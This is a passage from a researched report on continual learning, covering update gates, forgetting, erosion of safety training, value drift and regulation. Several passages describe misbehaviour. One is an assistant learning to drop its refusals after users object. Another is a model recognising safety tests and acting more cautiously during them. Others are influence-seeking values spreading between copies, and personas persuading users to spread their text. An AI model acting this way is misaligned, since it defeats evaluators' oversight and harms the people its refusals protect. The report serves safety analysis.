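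Wang and colleagues report better learning and retention than with ordinary sequential updates. The model tended to pick layers with high Fisher information, where the loss is sensitive to changes. This is surprising, because Elastic Weight Consolidation uses the same measure to decide which weights to protect. The two need not conflict, because SCoL chooses whole layers while Elastic Weight Consolidation protects individual weights. Perhaps a small change to a sensitive layer can also store a new fact with less disturbance than a large change elsewhere.

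SCoL also has a version for passages without questions. It measures learning by how much more probable the passage becomes, and forgetting by how much less probable earlier passages become. An operator could use this version on any text, but the reward would favour predicting a false passage accurately as much as a true one.

### Resetting part of the network

The gates above act before or during an update, but a reset undoes the change afterwards. RDumb resets the model on a fixed schedule, which also discards any useful adaptation, and accuracy drops after each reset. Lim and colleagues' own method, adaptive and selective reset (ASR), restores only part of the network, and only when the model's predictions suggest that it is failing.

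The warning sign is a loss of variety. For each batch of pictures, ASR computes an average prediction and measures its concentration:

concentration = Σ p ln p

The concentration is the negative of the average prediction's entropy. If the average prediction gives four animals 25 per cent each, the concentration is −1.39. If it gives one animal 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the concentration rises to about −0.17. ASR resets layers when the current concentration exceeds a running average of recent values. It starts with the layers closest to the output, because damage from wrong labels tends to begin there, and it resets more layers when the excess is larger. It also pulls weights that mattered for earlier pictures back towards their accumulated values, to recover some of what the reset erased.

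At the hard level of the long benchmark, a recent adaptation method called ROID scored 12.5 per cent by itself, 15.4 with RDumb's resets and 22.2 with ASR. For EATA's filter alone, the corresponding figures were 0.3, 9.8 and 17.1. At the easy level, where collapse is less of a threat, ASR raised ROID's score by only 1.5 points. Choosing when to reset and how much of the network to restore both helped ASR. In a test on a single sequence per level, the full method reached 21.4 per cent accuracy at the hard level, compared with 17.2 when resets came at fixed intervals and 16.0 when every reset restored the whole network.

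In a test on the hard data, concentration closely tracked accuracy, with a correlation of magnitude 0.88. But ASR can help without recognising collapse reliably. When Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold so that ASR reset the model more often, even while it was adapting correctly, accuracy improved. They think that interrupting a run of biased updates helps whether or not the model is close to collapse. This makes ASR more robust, but it also means that some of its success comes from undoing updates more often rather than from accurately identifying the harmful ones.

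The exact measure still mattered. ASR averages the network's raw scores and then converts them to probabilities, and reversing that order reduced accuracy at the hard level to 0.7 per cent in one test. The original order gives more weight to the model's most confident predictions, which contribute most to collapse. Lim and colleagues chose the method's settings using part of one hard sequence, so an operator without comparable test data would have to guess them.

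Low variety in predictions is also only one symptom of bad learning. A classifier that had learned to swap the labels for cats and dogs would give predictions as varied as before, so ASR would not intervene.

### Testing an update before keeping it

An operator who has problems with known answers can use them to test an update directly. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. SEAL limits self-edits to training data and settings, but *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a model that writes a program to change its own weights without gradient steps. That system keeps an edit only if it improves the model's results on problems that the editing model never sees. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) uses paired tests, in which the edited model and the original answer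 the same problems with the same random seeds.

*Third Eye* (Dutta, Sneha and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test of this kind of gate because it also measures what happens after the next update. It tested five language models, each with 3 to 8 billion weights, on mathematics and programming. Each model tried problems, made several attempts to correct its failures, and trained on two corrections that an outside checker had approved. The researchers made three alternative updates this way and picked the one that did best on one set of questions. They then let each updated model repeat the process, and scored all the versions on a separate set of questions.

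The score is the average change in accuracy on the practised task, on unfamiliar problems of a similar kind, and on general knowledge. In the main comparison, which covered two of the models, the selected updates looked harmless at the first step, scoring +0.02 percentage points, while the average update without selection scored −0.69. After one more update, the models that had received the selected updates scored −1.76. The test had therefore picked out the less harmful updates, but the gain did not last through further learning.

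SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, lost 3.4 points at the first step and 7.7 in total, while one Qwen model barely changed and the evidence on a larger one was inconclusive. In the worst cases, most of the loss was on the task the model had practised and on similar problems, with hardly any on general knowledge, so a gate that checked only whether the model had forgotten old facts would have missed it.

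Dutta and colleagues also tried a stricter gate, which accepted an update only if accuracy rose on the practised task and did not fall on the other two measures. It accepted 22 per cent of the selected updates. The result was 0.27 points worse than never updating, though the margin of error included a small gain. The gate therefore prevented most of the harm but showed no benefit.

These updates were unusually narrow, with each consisting of 50 steps on two examples, and larger batches might do better. Using fewer steps or pooling more corrections brought no clear improvement, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule one out. Replacing the model's corrections with the official solutions to the same problems made the updates 11.6 points worse, perhaps partly because the official solutions were shorter and in a different style. Every lesson in both cases was correct, so checking that a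 lesson is correct does not guarantee that training on it will help.

The questions used to evaluate an update also have to be separate from those used to select it. In a smaller check, Dutta and colleagues picked the best of three updates and scored it on the same questions, which exaggerated its value by about 2 points, more than most of the real effects in the main comparison. A live system that reused the same test after every update would keep running into this problem, because it would gradually select for updates that happened to suit those questions.

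### Learning in a separate phase

Testing is easier if the system stores new experiences and learns from them later, away from users. A program can then compare the experiences, discard duplicates and contradictions, and mix the rest so that a user's later statements don't overwrite earlier ones. This offline consolidation resembles the way the hippocampus, in theory, trains the cortex by replaying memories.

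SEAL's test with 200 passages is close to this arrangement, since the model wrote notes on all of them and then trained on the whole collection in one run. It answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 47.0 per cent when it learned each passage alone. The researchers attribute the difference to interference between passages, but the drop is modest for learning 200 at once. With notes written by GPT-4.1, accuracy fell by nearly 7 points in the same change, so material that works well for one passage does not always work well in a collection.

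SCoL provides some contrary evidence. Wang and colleagues report that it learned and retained more than an adapter trained offline on all the passages together, even though SCoL updated the model one passage at a time. Choosing the right location for each update may therefore matter more than having all the material at once. The main attraction of an offline phase is the chance to reject bad experiences, but neither experiment tested this because the researchers had selected the passages beforehand.

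### What surprise and confidence miss

Several of these gates rely on the model's own probabilities, either by favouring what surprises it or by trusting what it is sure of. A small calculation shows the limits of both. The surprise of a statement is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model reads 1,000 statements:

| Statements | Number | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
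| True and familiar | 900 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| True and new | 50 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| False | 50 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

A gate that admits only statements with a surprise above 1 will let in both new truths and falsehoods. False statements then make up 50 per cent of what the model learns, although they are only 5 per cent of what it reads. A gate that admits only what the model already finds probable will keep out the falsehoods, but also everything new. Moving the threshold does not help, because the new truths and the falsehoods have the same score. Separating them requires information other than the model's probability for the statement, such as a second source or a later result.

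The better a model knows a subject, the more falsehoods about it stand out, so a surprise gate can perform worst on subjects the model knows well. Noise is also a problem because it never becomes predictable. However many random strings a model has trained on, each letter in a new one has a probability of 1 in 26 at best, a surprise of 3.26 nats. A gate that selects only for surprise would keep admitting such strings.

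Tozzi's simulation contains a mild version of this. Most of the updates came from disturbances that temporarily blended patterns from the network's ordinary input, and larger errors tended to cause larger weight changes. The network therefore changed most in response to events that carried little information about its usual input.

A gate based on confidence fails in the opposite way. It is useful when a model is less confident on the inputs it gets wrong, as is partly true of a classifier on lightly blurred photographs. But the accountant's chatbot would be highly confident about the old tax threshold, so a filter like EATA's would select those questions to learn from.

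### Comparing the signals

The table shows what each gate relies on during use and what it can miss.

| Gate | Decision | Signal during use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EATA and SAR | Whether to learn | The model's confidence | Confident mistakes |
| Backpropamine | How strongly | A signal the network learned to produce in training | Situations unlike its training |
| SEAL | What the lesson is | Writing habits learned from tests with answers | False passages; loss of earlier lessons |
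| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Which weights | Slot use compared with ordinary text | Whether the material is true |
| SCoL | Which weights | Choices learned from rewards for learning and retention | False passages |
| ASR | Whether to keep it | Variety of predictions | Mistakes that leave predictions varied |
| Third Eye's stricter gate | Whether to keep it | A separate test with answers | Effects of later updates |

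*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks signals from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's assessment of itself. It reports stronger demonstrated improvement for signals higher in the ranking. It also cites earlier work that found that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and can make their answers worse by trying.

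The survey compares different systems on different tasks, so it cannot isolate the effect of the signal. For example, proof checkers exist only where success is easy to define, and such tasks may be easier to improve on for other reasons. Experiments that change only the signal are better evidence, and in three of them success depended heavily on it. Sparse memory fine-tuning caused more forgetting when Lin and colleagues gave it the wrong reference text, and ASR nearly stopped working when Lim and colleagues changed how it measured variety. With the same request, SEAL's notes improved from 39.7 to 47.0 per cent after training on test results.

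Third Eye is the main reason not to take the ranking too literally. Its gate used an outside checker for the lessons and tested the updates separately, so its signals rank well above those of EATA or ASR, but it still did no better than leaving the model alone. The signals that protected networks best often described the network itself, such as which slots a subject uses or how varied the network's predictions are. These signals can keep an update from doing damage even when nobody knows whether the lesson is true.

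### Longer and messier streams

None of these experiments tested a gate on an uncurated stream of data from real users. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 facts that were all correct, and Dutta and colleagues followed each model for only two updates. Wang and colleagues found that SCoL's choices carried over from short training streams to longer ones, but those streams came from a standard collection of long documents.

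ASR was tested on the longest streams, but they consisted of artificially damaged photographs from a standard set. To make the timing less regular, Lim and colleagues had each kind of damage last for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches, chosen at random. On one hard sequence with ROID, RDumb's fixed resets now scored 16.0 per cent, slightly worse than the 16.5 per cent without added resets, while ASR scored 21.6 per cent. ASR also kept its lead when some classes appeared much more often than others. These tests cover irregular timing and unbalanced data, but not people who repeat a falsehood or try to get the gate to accept one.

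Cursor's tests of new Composer versions are closer to that situation because the updates come from real users. But each version passes or fails as a whole, so if it passes, users get the bad changes along with the good ones.

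## Whether an updated model remains the one that was tested

If Cursor's Composer kept learning from each user after its release, its weights would soon differ from those Cursor tested. The test results would still be useful if its behaviour stayed nearly the same, so it matters how much models change when developers keep updating them.

### Skills that models lose

In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) updated three models of about a billion weights each, small enough to run on a laptop. They trained each model on 500 central bank statements, then 500 school science questions, then 500 arithmetic problems, putting all the changes into one low-rank adapter. The table gives average accuracy across the three tasks, in per cent.

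| Model | Before | After banking | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 40.4 | 52.2 | 43.8 | 32.0 |
| Llama | 42.5 | 53.7 | 57.8 | 48.5 |
| Qwen | 38.0 | 52.4 | 61.0 | 59.1 |

The first update helped all three models about equally, but by the end Gemma was worse than before the updates began, while Qwen kept most of its gains. The data and settings were the same for all three, so an operator who had tested only Qwen would have had no reason to expect trouble with Gemma. Training on arithmetic also lowered every model's arithmetic score, by 11 to 21 points.

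*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025) similarly reports that its two models improved in specialist knowledge over a series of updates but got worse at reasoning and reading comprehension.

Other studies found much less forgetting. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained six models further on newer text and tested them on 13 older tasks. Every model's average score stayed within one percentage point of the original. On one test of common sense, some models lost more than two points, and the models that had learned the most about recent events lost the most.

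An average can hide losses, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another keeps the same score. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. Some of these are lucky guesses that the model failed to repeat. On questions with *k* options, the share to expect from luck is:

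(1 − accuracy before) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Suppose a model scores 70 per cent on a four-option test both before and after training, but 15 per cent of its answers have gone from right to wrong. Luck accounts for 0.3 ÷ 3 × 0.3 = 3 per cent, so the model has forgotten how to answer about 12 per cent of the questions and learned to answer as many others.

Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 30 combinations of model and training method. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, well below what earlier research on continual learning had suggested, and larger models tended to forget less. Models forgot more about culture than about most other subjects. Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in how the models answered. For example, a model specialised in programming might answer a question about a US president with code that contained the president's name.

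This is good evidence that updating a language model doesn't have to ruin it. But the developers of the models in that study had chosen the training data and published only the versions they were satisfied with. When a model learns from whatever its users type, nobody makes those choices. Small personal models like Gemma also have less spare capacity.

The kind of training signal may also affect how much a model forgets. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on one task after another and found little forgetting with reinforcement learning, but severe forgetting when the models copied example actions. Copying makes the example actions more likely even if the model would almost never have taken them, so it can require a larger change to the model. In language models, however, Harmon and colleagues found that the two kinds of training produced similar patterns of forgetting.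 The robot result also depended on starting from a large pretrained model.

### Losing the ability to learn

A model can keep everything it knows and still lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) gave neural networks long series of tasks. With standard training, the networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks, until they learned no better than a shallow network.

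Their remedy was an algorithm that replaces units (a network's artificial neurons) that contribute little. It estimates a unit's usefulness from how active the unit is and how large its outgoing weights are. Occasionally, it gives one of the least useful units new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The zeros keep the new unit from affecting the network's answers until training changes those weights. If the algorithm replaces one unit in 10,000 at each update, a layer of 2,000 units gets a new one every five updates.

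This kept the networks able to learn, but it did not necessarily preserve their existing behavior. A unit that matters only for rare inputs could look useless by this measure. If a refusal that few users trigger depended on such a unit, the remedy might remove that refusal.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) examines plasticity loss in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that represents individual tokens. The models trained on eight languages in a repeating cycle, with 5 billion tokens per language in each cycle. At the end of a cycle, the researchers copied the model, measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese, and then discarded it.

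At first, practice with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster, but eventually all the models learned it more slowly. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, while one with 83 million weights began to decline after the seventh. Larger models began to decline later, but the delay grew more slowly than model size, so the researchers doubt that size alone can prevent the decline. Mixing all the languages together instead of switching between them did not prevent it either.

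Seven cycles amount to 280 billion tokens and more than half a million updates. One person's conversations would never supply that much text, but those of millions of people sharing a model could. Every update in the experiment covered about half a million tokens, so the results don't show whether the amount of text or the number of updates matters more. If the number of updates matters more, a model that learned from every message would reach a dangerous number much sooner.

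Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that growing weights and inactive units, among other signs, accompanied the decline, but they could not identify a cause. A model in this condition could still pass a test of its knowledge. The fault would appear when someone tried to correct the model and the correction took longer than expected to work.

### What happens to safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and this training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how the safety of a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights changed as it learned medicine, law and programming in turn. Their safety score averages refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias.

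| Training method | Safety | New subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| Ordinary adapter | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 52.1 | 59.4 | 45.3 |
| One-tenth safety examples | 64.8 | 60.9 | 45.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 |

With an ordinary adapter, the safety score fell by more than half while general knowledge fell by 1.3 points. An operator who tested only general knowledge would have concluded that the updates were harmless. A second model, made by Mistral, showed the same pattern. Both models date from 2023, and more recent safety training may withstand updates better.

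Brief updates during use can also weaken a model's trained refusals, as Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026).

Some training examples do more of this damage than others. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that examples with large gradients did more harm than the rest and pushed models back toward their behaviour before safety training. Leaving those examples out preserved more of the safety training, and the models still learned their new tasks competitively. Surprising text usually produces large gradients, so a gate based on surprise could select the examples that do the most damage.

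### How a test result goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a coding assistant might stop refusing harmful requests without anyone attacking it. Before release, evaluators confirm that the assistant will not write malicious software. In use, it sometimes refuses a reasonable request, and the user objects that they are a security professional who needs the code for a test. Many of these users are telling the truth. If the updates reward the assistant for satisfying users, it learns that giving way after an objection is usually rewarded.

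Suppose 100 people object to a refusal and five of them mean harm. If the assistant gives way every time, all 100 are satisfied, and the reward doesn't distinguish the five from the rest. After thousands of such conversations, the assistant no longer refuses the requests it refused in the test.

This scenario is hypothetical, but the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users suggests that its main assumption is realistic. The same assistant might also become more capable of harm by learning from legitimate discussions among security researchers. Or it might learn to recognise the formal wording of safety tests and behave more cautiously during them, in which case even a new test would give misleading results.

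The Initiative compares an evaluation of a learning model to something with a half-life. If each daily update had a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking a behaviour that the evaluators had confirmed, the chance that the behaviour was still intact would fall to about 50 per cent after 138 days and about 41 per cent after 180 days (0.995¹⁸⁰). In practice nobody knows the daily chance, so evaluators cannot say when their report will go out of date.

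Operators could test more often, but the Initiative warns that a model could learn from the tests and get better at passing them. Operators can avoid this by testing a copy and then discarding it, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did with Vietnamese. Expert testing for dangerous abilities is too expensive to repeat after every conversation, and quick automatic tests cover less.

Accidents would also be harder to investigate if a model kept learning while in use. Investigators would first have to establish what its weights were at the time of the accident, whereas with a frozen model they can test the same weights that caused the harm. They would then have to determine whether the fault came from the original training or from something the model learned later.

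### Three arguments about changed values

A model's goals might also change, and goals are harder to test than skills. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an online essay, describes three ways this could happen, based on arguments about future systems rather than observations of models that learn during use.

The essay's simplest argument is that developers would lose control over generalisation, which is how training affects a model's behaviour in situations the training did not cover. Before release, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad conduct, but a model that keeps learning while in use trains on whatever its work rewards. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people who negotiate for a living often get better at manipulation. A model could learn the same behaviour and repeat it outside the job. Researchers already know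 that training a model on narrow bad behaviour sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated situations, but they know much less about how many ordinary jobs would have this effect.

The second route is reflection. A model trained to be both helpful and honest will meet cases where it can't be both. It might reason its way to a simpler principle that settles them, as some people start from ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who judge actions only by their effect on welfare. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls this value systematisation. A frozen model's conclusions are usually lost when the conversation ends, but a learning model could store them and build on them. The essay acknowledges that other researchers disagree about what would trigger such a change. The change could be an improvement, but developers could not predict whether it would be.

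The third argument is that values can spread between copies of a model. If thousands of copies share weight updates or a memory, a value that one copy acquires can reach them all. Alex Mallen, whom the essay cites, argues that values which favour gaining influence are especially likely to spread, because they give a copy a motive to affect its successors. The nearest thing to evidence is a report by Adele Lopez on chatbot personas that persuaded users to publish text which would evoke the same persona elsewhere. Those personas relied on people to spread the text, whereas values could spread through shared memory or updates without people's help.

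All three arguments depend on how much the updates can change a model and whether people can read them as they can read written notes. According to the essay, companies probably won't offer the public a model with unlimited, unreadable updates, but open models of this kind will probably appear if the technique becomes common, and competition could then lead companies to offer them too.

It also describes advantages. A developer could correct a fault soon after it appeared, and an honest model that remembered its past actions could explain them better.

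### Limits on distance from the tested version

One of the Initiative's proposals is to keep a deployed model within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and to evaluate it again if it moves further away. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that the obvious measure, how far the weights have moved, is a poor guide to behaviour because the direction of the move matters so much.

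A better measure compares answers. Paula and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities a model now gives to possible next words, *p*, with those the original gave, *p*₀:

divergence = Σ p ln(p ÷ p₀)

If the original model began its reply to some request with "No" 90 per cent of the time and "Yes" 10 per cent, and the updated model begins with each 50 per cent of the time, the KL divergence of the updated model from the original is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.51. The divergence is zero if the percentages have not changed.

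On a fixed set of questions, Gemma's average divergence was 3.0 after the first update, compared with about 0.5 for the other two models. This was a warning sign that could not be seen in Gemma's accuracy, which had just risen by 12 points. But Qwen ended with a divergence of 3.3 and was still doing well. Across 18 updated versions, those with higher divergence tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.68. The correlation was −0.85 when the models learned the tasks in the original order and only −0.29 in reverse order. Paula and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the measure to set thresholds yet.

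A limit of this kind guarantees only that the model's answers to the chosen questions resemble the old ones on average. If a model's answer to one question in 1,000 changes completely, with a divergence of 5, the average rises by 0.005. Severe forgetting may therefore barely change the average, because it is often concentrated in a few places. In *Adversarial Latent Embedding Repair for LLM Continual Learning*, Xia, Tong and colleagues report severe losses of this kind even after narrow updates. Their method searches for the internal inputs on which the updated model differs most from a frozen copy, then trains the model to match the copy there. The search finds more changes than a fixed list of questions would, but it can still miss some.

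A limit also applies equally to good and bad changes. For example, when the accountant's chatbot learns the new tax threshold, its answers about that threshold should change a great deal.

The Initiative hopes that engineers will eventually monitor a model's mechanisms as well as its answers. If they knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, they could check those features after every update and notice damage before the model failed to refuse. Current tools describe a model whose weights stay fixed. To monitor an updated model, the tools would have to follow features that move, as the patterns in Pashakhanloo's simulated networks did.

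### Logs and rollback

An operator who records each update and saves checkpoints can look for the point where a fault appeared and return to an earlier version. Restoring the tested checkpoint recovers exactly the weights that passed the test. It is much harder to remove the effects of one bad update while keeping what the model learned later.

The taxi program shows why. After a driver typed 60 euros instead of 6, its rate jumped from 3 to 13.8 euros per kilometre. Suppose the next driver correctly reports 6 euros for a 2 km trip. The program had predicted 27.60, so the update lowers the rate by 4.32, to 9.48. The operator then finds the typing error in the log and subtracts the 10.8 that it added. But the second update lowered the rate only because the first had raised it, so the rate is now −1.32, and the program predicts a fare of −2.64 euros for the same trip.

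The reliable method is to restore the checkpoint from before the error and repeat all the later updates without it, which here gives the correct rate of 3. This takes as much computation as the original updates did, and the operator must have kept the data, which for a chatbot means storing every user's conversations. A log helps only once somebody notices a problem, and users may not complain if the model gradually refuses fewer requests.

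### Separate stable and changeable parts

The Initiative also suggests keeping safety behaviour in a part of the system that never changes while another part learns. Low-rank adapters seem to offer this already, because the original weights stay frozen.

When a model is updated through adapters, its answers depend on both the original weights and the adapters. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, updates to adapters cut the safety score from 91.4 to 43.6. Keeping the original weights intact therefore guarantees that engineers can safely return to the original model, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the combined model. A separate safety classifier with fixed weights has the advantage that learning in the main model can't alter it. However, it would still have to judge text from a model that might no longer write the way it did when engineers tested the two together.

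Guo and colleagues restricted updates more selectively. Their method, SafeAnchor, uses 500 examples of safe behaviour to identify which directions of change in the adapter's weights affect safety most, then removes most or all of the part of each gradient that points in those directions. The model can still learn from the rest of the gradient. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the first direction is fully protected, the update uses (0, 4). The method made each training step about 18 per cent slower.

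The separation cannot be complete, because changes in unprotected directions can still affect safety indirectly. The method offers no formal guarantee, and its evidence comes from two models and three subjects. Even with its other safeguards, the safety score fell from 91.4 to 85.2. If every three updates lowered the score by the same proportion, it would fall below half its original value after 30 updates.

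### Repeating the safety training

SafeAnchor has another safeguard that should act before then. After each subject, a program checks how many of 200 harmful requests the model refuses. If the refusal rate is more than 5 per cent below the original, the model trains for another 200 steps on a mixture that includes safety examples. This happened three times in 15 updates. Because the comparison is always with the original rate, small losses also trigger this training once they add up to more than 5 per cent.

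A simpler approach is to mix safety examples into all the training. When these examples made up a tenth of the data, the final safety score was 64.8, well above the 43.6 without them but far below the original. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests doing a small amount of character training, which teaches a model how to behave, before each daily release. Its authors are cautiously optimistic that such training will become robust enough to survive a lot of later learning.

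Repeated training can restore the behaviours it covers, at least until the next update, but it gives no assurance about situations missing from the training examples. If the model recovers its refusals in the test but not elsewhere, the operator will still see a good score. The repair also changes the weights, so nobody has fully tested the repaired model.

### Updates with a proof

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) aim to guarantee, before an update takes place, that the model will still meet a chosen requirement, such as at least 90 per cent accuracy on an earlier task. They set a lower and an upper limit around each current weight so that every combination of weights within the limits meets the requirement. Any training method can then produce an update, and the program moves any weight outside its limits back to the nearest one.

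Suppose the taxi program must stay within 0.60 euros of the correct fare for a 2 km trip in its first city, where *w* should be 3. Updates must then keep *w* in a box from 2.7 to 3.3. A driver who reports a fare of 60 euros can't raise *w* above 3.3. But if the program moves to the second city, where the rate is 2, *w* can't fall below 2.7, and the program will quote at least 5.40 euros for a 4-euro trip. The guarantee holds whatever the data contain, so it limits correct updates as well as mistaken ones. A frozen model is the extreme case, in which the box contains only one value of *w*.

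A large network has too many possible settings in the box to check each one, so the method calculates the range of possible signals one layer at a time. If a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 multiplies an input of 1, the signal lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The calculation treats signals as independent, which makes the ranges too wide. If a later layer subtracts one copy of this signal from another, the true result is always zero, but the calculated range is −0.2 to 0.2. These errors grow with the depth and width of the network, so the certified box has to be small, especially for the early layers. This leaves the network little room to learn.

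The certificate also rests on a limited number of test examples. To be confident about similar examples that it has not seen, the operator needs a margin:

margin = √(ln(1 ÷ β) ÷ 2N)

Here *N* is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 1,000 examples and a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. So to promise 90 per cent accuracy, the operator must show that accuracy on the examples is at least 93.9 per cent, even in the worst case inside the box.

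The only network certified from end to end in the experiments was a small one that recognised handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers (a type suited to images) and a final layer. Learning two tasks took 43 seconds, including about 13 to calculate the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. For hate speech and the sentiment of multilingual text, the researchers froze the large language models they used and certified only a final layer that classified the models' outputs. They obtained useful guarantees for that layer, sometimes with no loss of accuracy on the new task.

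Nobody has shown that this method would work for all the weights of a chatbot. Each new task adds its own box, and the weights must stay where all the boxes overlap, so the room for learning shrinks. The proof also covers only the property that someone chose to measure, on inputs like those in the test. It could establish that a filter still catches 90 per cent of familiar kinds of hate speech, but not that a chatbot will refuse a harmful request unlike any of the test examples.

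### What the law requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for medical device software that will change after approval. As Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note, it allows changes that the maker planned in advance and can show to be safe. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will carry out and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application.

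A plan for a program that reads X-rays might allow retraining on new images, provided the program still detects at least 90 per cent of the fractures in a fixed test set. In its guidance, the FDA asks whether changes will happen automatically and whether they will be the same on every device, so a plan could in principle cover a program that learns separately at each hospital. The FDA asks for tests against criteria set in advance, not for a mathematical proof. This suits periodic retraining well, but a program that changed after every patient would need retesting after each one.

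The Initiative says that current rules, including the EU's AI Act, assume a clear line between development and deployment. That is only partly true of the AI Act, which has provisions for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a hiring program that favours graduates of one university might then learn from the careers of the people it selected. Providers must design the system to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

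Article 43 covers the conformity assessment, which a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Like the FDA's plans, this rule handles drift poorly, because nobody chooses those changes. If unplanned learning affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, the provider needs a new assessment, but the provider first has to notice the change.

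Providers do not have to meet these requirements yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts. Continuing to learn does not by itself make a system high-risk, so a general chatbot that updated its weights during use would fall under either article only if its provider intended it for a high-risk purpose.
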